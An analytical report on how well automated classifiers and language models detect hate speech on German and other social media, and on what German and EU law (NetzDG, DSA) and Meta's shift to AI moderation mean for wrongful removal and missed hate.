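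High scores on HateCheck were easy to get, since even the weakest German model reached 77%. The same model scored 3% on the random tweets. The 64.3% on academic datasets may also be too high, because the sample came from all the existing German datasets the researchers could find, and GELECTRA had probably been trained on some of them.

A random ranking would have scored about 1% on the tweets, so 19.3% is far better than chance. Much of the drop may be due to hate being rare in the tweets. Suppose 15% of the academic texts were hateful. (The weakest model scored 18% on them, so the real share was probably no higher than that.) A classifier with 64% precision on those texts would have only about 9% precision where 1% of posts are hateful, even if it caught the same share of hateful posts and wrongly flagged the same share of harmless ones.

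This comparison is rough, because average precision covers all thresholds and the calculation covers only one. But it suggests that GELECTRA was not necessarily worse at telling hateful tweets from harmless ones than the scores imply. Without human review, it would still delete harmless tweets.

The other languages were no better suited to automatic removal. Tonneau and colleagues found no language or country in which the best model had both precision and recall above 50% at any threshold.

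### What the models mistook for hate

Offensive tweets were the largest source of false alarms. On average, they made up 32% of the best model's 50 highest-scoring tweets in each language or country, and 38% of the top 0.5% in the 2026 audit. One tweet that annotators labelled offensive told a "fool" to stop spewing rubbish.

Offensive tweets that are not hateful share much of their vocabulary with hate speech, and they outnumbered hateful tweets 2.5 to 1 in French and 19 to 1 in Portuguese. A model that mislabels only a small share of them as hate can therefore produce more false alarms than correct flags.

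Models also flagged tweets that quoted hate, such as one asking whether it was "the political scientist" who had called Ukrainians subhuman. Even the most extreme wording can be misleading. The audit team searched all 375 million tweets for nine phrases that explicitly call for killing, including the German "Juden vergasen" (gas the Jews). After reading the 90 matches, the team counted only five as genuine violent hate. A filter that deleted all 90 would have been wrong 94% of the time.

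Other false alarms differed from hateful tweets by only a few letters. Tonneau and colleagues cite a tweet calling emigration a catastrophe, which a model could easily confuse with the same complaint about immigration. Some replies would have been impossible to judge without reading the conversation, such as one that consisted of a remark about illegal migrants and the words "they say it themselves".

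To study missed hate, the researchers looked at hateful tweets that the best model had not ranked in its top 1%. Attacks on political groups were overrepresented among these tweets in ten of the twelve samples, and attacks based on gender in seven. Academic datasets contain relatively little political hate, so the models had probably been trained on few examples of it.

Models tended to do better where the groups attacked in academic datasets resembled the groups attacked on Twitter (correlation 0.76). The amount of labelled data made no detectable difference. This is a useful hint for anyone collecting training data, but it rests on only twelve languages and countries. Average precision also tends to rise when hate is more common, and India had both the most hate (1.7%) and the best score (43%). Differences in how common hate is may therefore explain part of the correlation.

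### Why one study found four times as much German hate

HateDay estimates that 1.0% of German tweets are hate speech, and the 2026 audit estimates 0.25%. Both studies sampled the same day, so the difference must come from how they labelled the tweets or from chance.

Politics is probably the main reason HateDay's rate of hate, 1.0%, is higher than the audit's 0.25%. HateDay counts "Greens are vermin" as hateful, and 66% of the hate in its German sample had political targets. The audit follows Twitter's rules of the time, which protected people on grounds such as race, ethnicity, nationality, religion, gender and sexual orientation, but not political affiliation. Without the political cases, HateDay's rate falls to about 0.34%. The audit found only 74 hateful tweets in 30,000, so chance could account for much of the remaining gap.

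The audit's headline figure of 0.29% is an average over eight languages, whose individual figures ranged from 0.11% in Portuguese to 0.60% in French. It isn't directly comparable with HateDay's figure for German alone.

Under the definition of hate speech used here, the tweet about the Greens is offensive rather than hateful. A model that flagged it would be counted as correct in HateDay but wrong in the audit. This difference in labelling probably explains part of the fall in Perspective's average precision for German, from 0.19 in HateDay to 0.12 in the audit. Relative to chance, however, Perspective did better in the audit, where its average precision was about 48 times that of a random ranking, up from 19 times in HateDay.

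Even a prevalence of 0.25% means about 3,200 hateful German tweets a day. Someone who reads 200 German tweets a day in the order they appear would see one about every two days. The audit team expects people to see more hate in feeds that favour posts with many reactions.

### What automatic deletion would do

The 2026 audit tested what would happen if a platform deleted every tweet a model flagged. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. A low threshold caught most of the hate but also flagged a large number of other tweets, while a high one missed most of the hate and still flagged many tweets that were not hateful.

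The audit gives no confusion matrix for German, but its staffing estimates for human review make a rough calculation possible. They imply that, to include 80% of the hateful German tweets, moderators would have to read the 6% or so that Perspective scored highest. If the platform deleted those tweets instead, this would be the result for one day:

| | Deleted | Left online |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful German tweets | 2,600 | 600 |
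| Other German tweets | 79,000 | 1.2 million |

Twitter would delete about 30 other tweets for each hateful one. Many of the 79,000 non-hateful tweets would be rude, but Twitter's hate speech rules did not forbid them.

HateDay's results support the same conclusion, although it defines hate more broadly. To catch more than 80% of the hate, an operator would have to flag at least 10% of all tweets. Flagging only 1% would catch between 20% and 40% of the hate in most languages.

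The models' scores were much better for ranking tweets than for choosing which to delete. Across the languages in the audit, about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score, which makes the scores useful for choosing what a moderator should read first. Deleting that whole group would work very badly, because at the average prevalence of 0.29%, more than 95% of the tweets in it would not be hateful.

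The audit team also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which was released three years after the tweets were posted. The team gave the model a definition of hate speech and had it answer 1 or 0 for each tweet. It had high recall but very low precision.

The prompt may have made this worse. In it, the team told GPT-5.1 to leave merely offensive or political posts alone, but to count "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group as hate. The annotators followed Twitter's policy, which covered direct attacks and the promotion of violence. Some of GPT-5.1's false alarms may therefore be tweets that the team had told it to flag. The team used a single prompt without examples, although Umansky and colleagues had found that different instructions could greatly change how many comments a model flagged.

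### Would newer models do better?

Stronger models have come out since GPT-5.1 and would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but no one seems to have published a test of them on a random sample of German posts.

The closest evidence comes from English newspaper comments. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) covers 60,668 comments, a 5% sample of the Civil Comments collection. Human raters considered 7.5% of them toxic, while Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, flagged 27.1%. Sonnet caught about three quarters of the toxic comments, but only about a fifth of the comments it flagged were toxic.

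The researchers also adjusted the threshold so that Sonnet flagged exactly as many comments as the human raters. Precision and recall were then both about 38%. Llama, an open model, reached 36% in the same test, so the choice of model made little difference. The raters judged toxicity, which is much more common than hate speech, so the share of correct flags could be even lower for hate speech alone.

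Other recent tests still use curated data. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested Jev and Laya, two new models that read written rules and return a choice or a probability instead of free text. Jev matched or beat specialised systems in several tests. But one of the five datasets pairs every rule-breaking Reddit comment with an acceptable one, so half of its comments break a rule. The researchers removed the hateful posts from another dataset and kept only the offensive and normal ones, so that test can't show whether Jev would avoid the most common mistake on Twitter, confusing offensive posts with hate.

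Better instructions alone would not be enough either. The most accurate system in von Cossel's study was Mistral Large with separate legal questions. About 9% of the posts in the collection were punishable, and 86% of the system's flags were correct. Its published scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the posts that were not punishable. If only 0.25% of posts were punishable, about one in seven of its flags would be correct. The share of correct flags would probably be even lower in ordinary traffic, since many hateful posts are not crimes.

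If 0.25% of tweets are hateful, a model that catches 90% of them must wrongly flag no more than about one in 440 of the other tweets for half its flags to be right. A current model may be able to do this, but it would be hard to prove because annotators disagree so often about which tweets are hateful.

### What Twitter removed

The 2026 audit also examined Twitter's own moderation. In February 2023, five months after the tweets were posted, the team checked which were still online. Of the 706 hateful tweets in the eight language samples, 144 (20.4%) were gone. In the German sample, 12 of 74 (16.2%) were gone.

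These figures probably overstate how many tweets Twitter removed. The team could see that a tweet had disappeared, but not whether Twitter or the user had deleted it. Twitter was clearly responsible only where it had suspended the account, which was the case for 8.6% of the hateful tweets overall and 9.5% of the German ones.

Harmless tweets disappear too. After adjusting for language and a few features of the tweets, the team found that hateful tweets were only 2.6 percentage points more likely to be gone than others, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was close to zero once the team also adjusted for users' profiles and other forbidden content. In that second comparison, scams were 29 percentage points more likely to be gone than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely.

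The severity of the hate made no visible difference to whether a tweet disappeared. Twelve of the 60 violent tweets (20%) were gone, practically the same rate as for the rest. One that stayed online called on people to hunt Muslims. The clarity of the case didn't matter either, as 20% of the tweets that all three annotators had called hateful were gone, compared with 21% of those that only one had.

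Hateful tweets that attracted many early reactions were, if anything, less likely to disappear. This is worrying because those are the tweets most people see. But the pattern was clear only in the language samples, not in the four countries.

With so few hateful tweets, the team could easily have missed moderate differences. The test could reliably detect a difference only if violent tweets disappeared at least about 15 percentage points more often than other hateful tweets. Twitter may also have shown some hateful tweets to fewer people without deleting them. The team looked for signs of this in the number of early reactions and found none for violent hate, but it had no data on how often people saw each tweet.

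The audit team blames the low removal rate on how Twitter used its resources, not on the limits of detection. The figures for scams support this only in part. Twitter's account suspensions accounted for 78 of the 83 scam tweets that disappeared. A new account that posts hundreds of links may be detectable from its behaviour, but recognising a hateful tweet requires understanding it. However, when the team adjusted for signs of automated accounts and other user characteristics, the difference for scams shrank by only about a quarter.

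### How far the results apply elsewhere

One day of tweets reflects that day's news. Pfeffer and colleagues attribute 16.6% of the uses of the 500 most common hashtags to the protests in Iran. The amount of hate and its targets could be quite different on the day of a German election or a terrorist attack.

The annotators also saw only text, so a tweet with a hateful picture and a harmless caption counted as harmless. Hate in images and videos would need separate tests.

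The tweets date from about a month before Elon Musk bought Twitter, so the results do not describe moderation on today's X. Twitter also changed owners during the five months before the removal check. The audit team attributes most of the result to the old management, which had about a month to act on the tweets. It also looked for users whose suspended accounts the new management had restored. It found 31 in the data, and none of their tweets was labelled hateful.

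The precision figures from Twitter are probably too low for a newspaper. Moderators at Der Standard had deleted 5.8% of the comments in the data that Krejca and colleagues used, though not all for hate. If 5.8% of comments were hateful, the error rates in the German calculation above would give a precision of about 45%, compared with 3% on Twitter. To find the figure for its own forum, a newspaper would have to label a random sample of its comments, including those its moderators have already deleted.

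## What missed hate and wrongful removal cost, and what German and EU law require

Missed hate mostly harms the people it attacks, while wrongful removal harms the person who wrote the post and anyone who would have read it. Neither mistake does the platform much harm unless users leave or a regulator steps in. Germany tried to change this with deadlines and fines, while the EU relies more on rules about how platforms explain and review their decisions.

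### Attacks on refugees

The strongest German evidence that online hate does harm offline is *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2019), which covers 3,335 incidents directed at refugees between January 2015 and early 2017. Two thirds (2,226) involved damage to refugee homes, 534 were assaults and 225 were arson attacks.

One study followed 4,466 German municipalities for 111 weeks. It counted the weekly posts about refugees on the Facebook page of the AfD, a far-right party that let anyone post there and set no rules against hateful comments. It also calculated the share of each municipality's population that was active on the page. In weeks with many posts about refugees, attacks on refugees rose more in municipalities where this share was high than where it was low.

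This is only a correlation, since towns with many AfD supporters might react more strongly to the same news even without Facebook. Müller and Schwarz therefore looked at large Facebook outages, which affected nine of the 111 weeks, and at hundreds of severe local internet outages. The link disappeared during outages. Since a server fault has nothing to do with the mood in a particular town, Facebook is probably part of the cause. The pattern also held when they measured Facebook use by the number of local users on Nutella's page, which has little to do with politics.

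Müller and Schwarz argue that Facebook spreads hostility that has other sources, which is a narrower claim than "hate speech causes violence". The outages also cut people off from everything else on Facebook, including news, lawful criticism of refugee policy and plans for demonstrations, so we can't tell from them how many attacks a platform would prevent by deleting only the hateful posts.

### Withdrawal from discussion and effects on health

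Many people who have not been targeted by hate comments say that such comments keep them from joining in online. In April and May 2019, the polling company YouGov surveyed 7,349 German internet users for the campaign group Campact. According to Campact's *Hass im Netz* (2019), 54% said that actual or threatened hate comments made them voice political opinions online less often. Only 8% had experienced such comments personally, so at least 46% of respondents had held back without being targeted.

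A later survey produced a similar result. It questioned about 3,000 users aged 16 and over in autumn 2023 (Ickstadt and Bernhard, *Hass im Netz kann alle treffen, Jugendliche ganz besonders*, 2024). More than half said that fear of online hate made them state their political views less often and take part in fewer discussions, according to *Neue bundesweite Studie* (2024), a press release from HateAid, which supports victims of online hate.

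Both surveys report people's own explanations of their behaviour. Neither compared how much respondents wrote before and after seeing hate, and some respondents may blame hate for a silence that has other causes. The surveys are good evidence that many Germans feel put off, but they can't reliably show how much discussion is lost. They also don't show how much improved detection would help, since rude comments that no hate speech rule forbids may put people off just as much.

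Of the just under 600 people in the 2019 survey who had been targets, 66% named at least one effect of the attacks (Grimme-Institut, 2023). Emotional stress was the most common (33%), followed by anxiety (27%), problems with self-image (24%) and depression (19%). The survey didn't measure their health before the attacks, so it can't show how much of the depression the attacks caused.

### What wrongful removal costs

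There is less evidence about the harm from wrongful removal than about the harm from missed hate, and much of it consists of individual cases. The harm is hard to measure because readers rarely notice that a comment is missing.

Some wrongly removed comments are political opinions. One comment that disappeared from a German Facebook page in 2023 said there was no climate crisis and that protecting the climate was a fantasy. The comment is wrong about the science but legal. Software trained on labels like those in the GermEval competition could also delete election campaigning.

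Minorities can be harmed by both missed hate and wrongful removal, because they are the main targets of hate and software often flags harmless posts that mention them. National law can add to this harm. von Wyl reports that the free speech researchers Jacob Mchangama and Natalie Alkiviadou warn about the principle that whatever is illegal offline should be illegal online. They say it would hurt queer people in Hungary, which has an anti-LGBT law, and critics of religion in Spain, where blasphemy is a crime.

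Deletion can also destroy evidence. According to the same two researchers, YouTube's automated moderation deleted thousands of videos in which members of the Syrian opposition had documented the civil war. Courts can use such material. In 2017, for example, the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for a Libyan commander, Mahmoud al-Werfalli, largely on the basis of videos from social media.

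Correctly removing a post can also destroy evidence that prosecutors need to charge its author. The NetzDG therefore required platforms to keep deleted illegal posts for ten weeks. Article 18 of the DSA requires platforms to tell the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, but not when they suspect an ordinary insult.

Users who lose a whole account can lose contacts, memories and sometimes income, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). The Centre, an independent body that reviews disputes between EU users and platforms, received more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts between June 2025 and March 2026. In one case, TikTok had suspended a Romanian user for hate speech. The Centre found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok accepted the decision.

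Wrongful removal may also reduce users' trust in platforms. The Centre hears from frustrated users every week, but people who file complaints aren't typical, so their messages can't show whether users in general trust platforms less.

### Germany's test of the over-blocking worry

Before the NetzDG, Germany relied on platforms to delete illegal posts voluntarily, but they didn't delete enough to satisfy the government. Eurozine's *No freedom to hate* puts Twitter's deletion rate at just 1%. The justice minister, Heiko Maas, argued that threats and defamation were depriving people of their freedom of speech, so deleting such posts would protect it.

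The Bundestag passed the law in June 2017. It applied to social networks with more than two million users in Germany and covered a list of existing offences, including insult and incitement to hatred. Once a user had reported a post, the platform had 24 hours to remove it if it was obviously illegal, and usually seven days in less clear cases. Fines could reach EUR 50 million. The law did not require platforms to use software or to search for illegal posts that nobody had reported.

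Critics predicted that platforms would delete too much, because the NetzDG threatened fines for leaving illegal posts online but set none for deleting lawful ones. Leuzinger writes that networks would probably prefer to delete a little too much when in doubt. But the effect might be weaker, because the authorities could fine a platform only for systematic failures, not for a single wrong decision, and because a platform that deletes too many posts annoys the users it earns money from.

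The German government evaluated the law in September 2020 but lacked the data to judge whether platforms' decisions to remove or keep posts were right, according to the University of Mannheim's *Data-driven Analysis of Hate Speech on German Twitter*.

The best causal evidence concerns the law's benefits. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) studied posts by AfD followers and attacks on refugees around the time the law took effect. It found that posts became less hateful and content about refugees became less inflammatory. It also found that the law reduced attacks on refugees by 1% for every standard deviation of exposure to far-right social media (a measure of how much exposure typically differs between places). This effect is small, but it is better evidence of what deleting posts can achieve than the effect of a Facebook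 outage, because it comes from moderation itself.

*Moderating Without Censuring*, by two of the three researchers (Schwarz and Jiménez-Durán), concludes that effective moderation can reduce hate without harming public debate. In support, people used the moderated platforms more after the law, which suggests that deletions did not drive users away in large numbers. But posts can become less hateful because a platform deletes hate, because it deletes anything heated, or because users write more cautiously, so the average tone of the remaining posts can't show how many lawful ones disappeared.

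### The study of deleted comments

For *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University that campaigns for free expression, had comments collected from 60 large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden. The German ones belonged to media outlets such as *Bild* and *Der Spiegel* and to politicians such as Alice Weidel and Markus Söder.

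For two weeks in the summer of 2023, a program saved the comments under recent posts every eight to ten minutes and noted which ones later vanished. Legal experts then read 1,000 vanished comments from each platform in Germany and France, and all of those from Sweden:

| | Germany | France | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook comments that vanished | 0.58% | 1.19% | 0.46% |
| YouTube comments that vanished | 11.46% | 7.23% | 4.07% |
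| Illegal share of vanished Facebook comments | 0.3% | 7.9% | 5.4% |
| Illegal share of vanished YouTube comments | 1.1% | 12.5% | 5.4% |

In Germany, 99.7% of the comments that disappeared from Facebook and 98.9% of those that disappeared from YouTube were legal. Across the six samples, more than half of the comments that disappeared were general expressions of opinion that didn't verbally attack anyone. The Future of Free Speech suggests that the NetzDG may have led platforms to delete too much, and that over-removal may be a bigger problem than under-removal.

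The figures don't fully support that conclusion. The think tank acknowledges that it could not tell who had deleted a comment. It could have been the platform, the newspaper or politician running the page, or the user who wrote it. Even a comment that a user deleted to correct a typo counts towards the 99.7%.

The Facebook results also fit poorly with the NetzDG explanation. The program collected about 353,000 Facebook comments each in Germany and France. If the German law had made Facebook delete many lawful comments on top of the illegal ones, more comments should have vanished in Germany than in France, but only about half as many did. Judging from the samples, about six of the vanished German comments were illegal, compared with about 330 of the French ones. A rise in lawful deletions can't explain why so few illegal comments vanished in Germany. French law, the choice of pages and the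 riots in France during the collection period may all have contributed to the difference.

The YouTube results fit the prediction better, since comments disappeared most often in Germany. But the German channels included Deutsche Welle, which often publishes in English for an international audience, so the comparison between countries is weak there too.

The method also missed any comment that a filter blocked before publication or that was removed before the program's next visit. If software catches the most blatant posts within minutes, the vanished comments in the study would look more harmless than deleted comments in general.

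The experts also didn't label the comments that stayed online, so the study can't show how many illegal comments the platforms missed, or whether that mistake was more common than wrongful removal.

Some legal labels also depended on context. In one German comment that the experts classed as illegal, the commenter wrote only that a man deserves a medal, and that he did his job and his boss then threw him out. Presumably the commenter was praising a crime shown in the video, but this isn't clear from the comment alone. The experts could see the video or post, but for replies they couldn't see the comment being answered.

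### Lawful speech that breaks house rules

Even when the platform itself deleted a legal comment, the deletion isn't necessarily a mistake. Spam counts as legal in this study, and it made up almost 30% of the vanished comments on the Swedish Facebook pages. The slogan "Ausländer raus" is also generally legal but breaks many platforms' hate speech rules, so deleting it is over-blocking if judged by the law but correct if judged by those rules.

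German law lets platforms be stricter than the Criminal Code. In July 2021 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that Facebook may in principle forbid lawful posts, provided it has an objective reason. But it must tell users about a deletion, give a reason and let them respond. Under Article 14 of the DSA, platforms may likewise have their own rules but must enforce them with due regard for freedom of expression.

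Over-blocking in the stricter sense means removing posts that break neither the law nor the house rules. The study of deleted comments can't measure this because nobody checked the comments against Facebook's or YouTube's rules. Users often couldn't have checked either, since only a quarter of the pages and channels published their own moderation rules.

Some critics object to the house rules because they let private companies forbid speech that parliaments have left legal. For this reason, *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* (Müller and Schwarz, 2025) favours basing moderation policies on existing laws. A classifier for such a policy would have to recognise whether speech is criminal, not just whether it is hateful, and the tests on section 130 showed that this is difficult.

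### What the DSA requires of automated moderation

The DSA, which replaced the NetzDG and has applied in full since 17 February 2024, sets no 24-hour deadline. Article 16 requires platforms to handle reports of illegal content in a timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner, and to tell the person who made the report if they used software to process it. Several other articles deal with automation more directly.

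Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish a report on their moderation at least once a year. The report must describe any automated tools, their purposes and safeguards, and give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Under Article 42, very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must break these indicators down by language.

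Article 15 doesn't define accuracy, so a platform could report the share of its decisions that were correct instead of precision and recall. That share means little when hate is rare. A platform can estimate precision by having people reread a sample of its removals, but to estimate recall, people must also read posts that the software left alone. In the first section's example of a million posts, someone who read 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged posts would find only about eleven hateful ones. Reading more of the posts that nearly reached the threshold, and weighting the results to correct for this, gives a better estimate for the same amount of reading.

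The Future of Free Speech notes that Meta reported having itself found between 88.8% and 94.8% of the content it acted on from April to September 2023. Finding a post automatically is different from automatically deciding to delete it, and "acting" included putting a warning over a photo. The percentages also don't measure how many of the actions were right.

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform that removes or hides a post, or suspends an account, to tell the user why. The platform must name the law or house rule it relied on and explain how to appeal. If software found the post or helped to make the decision, the platform must say so. Bulk commercial spam is exempt.

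Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, whether it removed their post or left up a post they reported. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform may not rely on software alone. The article doesn't explicitly require a person to reread every post. A platform could argue that having staff oversee the process is enough, though that would remove most of the protection.

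Under Article 21, users can also take the dispute, for free or for a nominal fee, to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide. If it sides with the user, the platform pays the body's fees. The platform has to cooperate in good faith but does not have to follow the decision. Users can still go to court.

The DSA allows platforms to use software to find, classify and delete a post without anyone reading it. The platform then has to give reasons and disclose that it used automation, but it has to involve staff only if the user complains. Article 35 lists better-resourced moderation among the ways very large platforms may reduce risks such as illegal hate, but it sets no minimum number of moderators.

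Newspapers have fewer duties under the DSA. One of its recitals gives a newspaper's comment section as an example of a minor feature that does not make the publisher an online platform. Articles 20 and 21 would then not apply, and small companies are exempt from them anyway. If a publisher let software delete comments, it would face less outside scrutiny than Facebook, and the DSA would not require it to have a complaints procedure.

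### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The most detailed recent figures on disputes cover the whole EU. Between April 2025 and March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. Germany ranked fifth by number of eligible disputes. Hate speech was the most common subject. These are the results of the disputes in which the Centre could examine the content:

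| Dispute | Decisions after review | Platform's decision overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech left up | 1,433 | 70% |
| Hate speech removed | 77 | 45% |
| All content left up | more than 2,100 | 63% |
| All content removed | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Suspended accounts | fewer than 150 | 35% |

Users choose to dispute decisions that look wrong to them, so these disputes don't show that platforms misjudge 70% of all the hate they leave up or 45% of everything they remove as hate speech.

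The share of appealed removals that are reversed can differ greatly from the share of all removals that are mistakes. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, each from a different user, and 2% of the removals are mistakes. If 5% of the 20,000 users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and one in a thousand of the other 980,000 do, there will be 1,000 justified appeals and 980 unjustified ones. A reviewer who gets every case right would then reverse 51% of the appealed removals, even though only 2% of all removals were mistakes. A platform that was wrong 20% of the time would have a reversal rate of only 20% if all its users were equally likely to appeal.

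Platforms also influence which cases the Centre can examine. If a post is still online, the Centre can open the user's link. If the post is gone, the platform has to supply it, and platforms did not do so in about two thirds of the decisions on removed content. The Centre then normally decides for the user by default. These default decisions made up 72% of the total. Nobody judged the content in those cases, but counting them as reversals would give a reversal rate of 88%.

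The 45% for removed hate speech is particularly uncertain because it is based on 77 decisions. Even if these were a random sample, the margin of error would be about eleven percentage points either way. The Centre checks decisions against the platforms' rules, not criminal law, and the rates cover decisions by people as well as by software.

Results from other settlement bodies can't simply be added to make a larger sample. DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* points out that the bodies started at different times, report on different periods and reject disputes for different reasons.

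The figures show that platforms make many mistakes in applying their own rules and fail to correct them. The Centre found 1,006 cases of hate speech that platforms had left up even though someone had reported them. This is consistent with the low removal rate in the Twitter audit, which used a random sample. To measure how often platforms remove posts wrongly, independent reviewers would also need to read a random sample of deleted posts.

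Winning a dispute may not help the user much either. The Centre took 65 days on average, and most online discussions are over by then. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that platforms also rejected or failed to answer many of the Centre's decisions on content they had left up, and that the content stayed online in the vast majority of those cases.

### How authorities enforce the rules

The European Commission supervises the largest platforms together with national regulators. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (federal network agency), received more than 2,000 complaints about possible breaches of the DSA in 2025 (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). Most concerned inadequate reasons for a platform's decision or reporting systems that were hard to use. The Bundesnetzagentur's June report, *Bericht des Digital Services Coordinator* (2026), describes the same kinds of complaint still coming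 in. These figures don't measure how many removals were wrong, but they suggest that many users don't get the explanation Article 17 requires.

HateAid tested the same rights from the victims' side between April 2024 and July 2025. It reported 301 posts it considered criminal to Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X, filed 134 internal complaints and took 50 cases to four out-of-court settlement bodies. The German body User Rights showed that quick decisions are possible, while bodies in Malta and Austria left cases untouched for months.

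Fines under the DSA can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, which for the largest companies is far more than the NetzDG's maximum of EUR 50 million. heise online's *DSA Report* mentions fines in the millions against X and others. The Commission fined X EUR 120 million in December 2025 for misleading blue check marks, a poor advertising archive and restricted data access for researchers, not for missed hate or wrongful removal.

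The large platforms have also signed a revised EU code of conduct on illegal hate speech. According to the European Commission's *First results published under revised code conduct countering illegal hate speech online*, independent auditors check their compliance every year, and the code serves as a benchmark for their duty under the DSA to reduce risks.

Critics see the same incentive to over-block in the DSA as in the NetzDG. In *Moderating Hate or Moderating Rights?*, Alkiviadou (2025) argues that both laws endanger free expression and equal treatment by handing decisions about speech to private companies. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, called accusations of censorship "complete nonsense" (PPC Land, *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act*). Users now have better means of challenging a removal than the NetzDG originally gave them. Finding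 out whether platforms also delete lawful speech less often would require random checks of removed posts, which the DSA doesn't expressly require platforms to publish.

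## Meta's replacement of human reviewers with AI

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is replacing many of the people who review flagged posts with large language models. It says the models make fewer mistakes than human reviewers, which would weaken the main argument for having a person decide on each post. Some Meta employees say the models remove harmless posts and perform poorly in languages other than English. Both could be right, because Meta's figure is an average, and the models could make fewer mistakes overall but more in some languages.

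### Fewer removals from January 2025

In January 2025, Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct and stopped proactively searching for most kinds of violations. It continued to search only for the most serious ones, such as terrorism and child exploitation, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. In early 2025, Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content, the fewest since 2018.

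That August, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that enforcement mistakes in the US had fallen by more than 75%. Much of this drop may come from removing less content, which also leaves more hate online, as raising a threshold does. It's hard to say how much more, since some of the posts Meta stopped removing no longer broke its rules.

Later that year Meta began to publish figures on precision. The news aggregator Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* reports precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, with at least 52.7 million wrongful removals on the two platforms in the third quarter, or more than half a million a day. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) presents the same result more flatteringly, saying that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content users produced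 in the quarter. That percentage is low mainly because Meta removes very little of what people post. None of these figures is specific to hate speech or to German.

### Language models take over reviews

Meta had used AI to detect bad posts for years, but people reviewed many of the doubtful ones. In May 2025, the company told WYSU (2025), a US public radio station, that language models were starting to outperform people "for select policy areas". Meta was also using them to screen out posts that it was highly confident broke no rules, so that reviewers could concentrate on the rest.

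On 19 March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would introduce more advanced AI systems across its apps, once they consistently performed better than its existing methods, and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the firms that had supplied reviewers. Meta said experts would train and check the systems, and people would still play a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. For many ordinary posts, this changes moderation from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop.

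The announcement reported early test results, none of which concerned hate speech. One system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Another stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught before.

Meta also said the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it had previously covered about 80 languages. German was almost certainly among the 80, so the wider coverage probably makes little difference to German users. The announcement gives no accuracy figures for any language.

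By June 2026, language models had replaced people for about half of all review requests, and Meta was aiming for 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year. Wallace's *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (2026) attributes these figures to the *Financial Times*. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), the newspaper's sources said Meta mainly wanted to save money for its AI investments. Meta denies this and says the reason is quality.

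It is less clear how many moderators have lost their jobs. Meta cut about 8,000 jobs on 20 May, roughly 10% of its staff, and Mark Zuckerberg called off a second round planned for November. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, which summarises a Reuters investigation, describes these cuts as company-wide and doesn't give a figure for moderation. The total also wouldn't include reviewers employed by outside firms. According to heise, those reviewers are the first to lose work, because Meta is not renewing some of the firms' contracts.

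In 2025 TikTok set out to make a similar change in Berlin by closing its trust and safety department, where about 150 people moderated German-language videos. The trade union ver.di organised strikes and said that AI and outside contractors would take over the work. The Berlin case affects German moderation directly, while Meta's announcement doesn't mention its German-speaking reviewers. But the labour dispute doesn't show whether the software makes more mistakes than the moderators did.

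### What employees and users describe

On 25 November 2026, the *Guardian* published interviews with unnamed Meta employees. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, they said that teams had shrunk and some had disappeared. The employees said that the AI systems often failed to understand nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. They also said that users now found it harder to get such mistakes corrected.

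The *Financial Times* had heard similar complaints in June. One insider said that the models still removed harmless content or made it harder to find, and that such a rapid change had too little oversight, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Others said that Meta lacked adequate measures of the models' performance. Meta rejects that criticism.

The employees can easily tell whether their colleagues have gone and whether anyone answers when they ask for help, but they are less able to tell whether the error rate has risen. Meta was already making more than half a million wrongful removals a day in 2025, so its staff would see many bad decisions even if the new systems were better than the people they replaced. The employees also referred to other languages without singling out German.

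Some failures are better documented because Meta has admitted them. On 17 October 2026, it suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. According to Wallace, Meta first attributed the suspension to unusually heavy activity on the account. A day later, it said that its network security systems had detected an AI tool reading posts in intense bursts and had wrongly taken action. The mistake was serious, but it is weak evidence of how well a language model recognises hate, because those systems look for suspicious behaviour.

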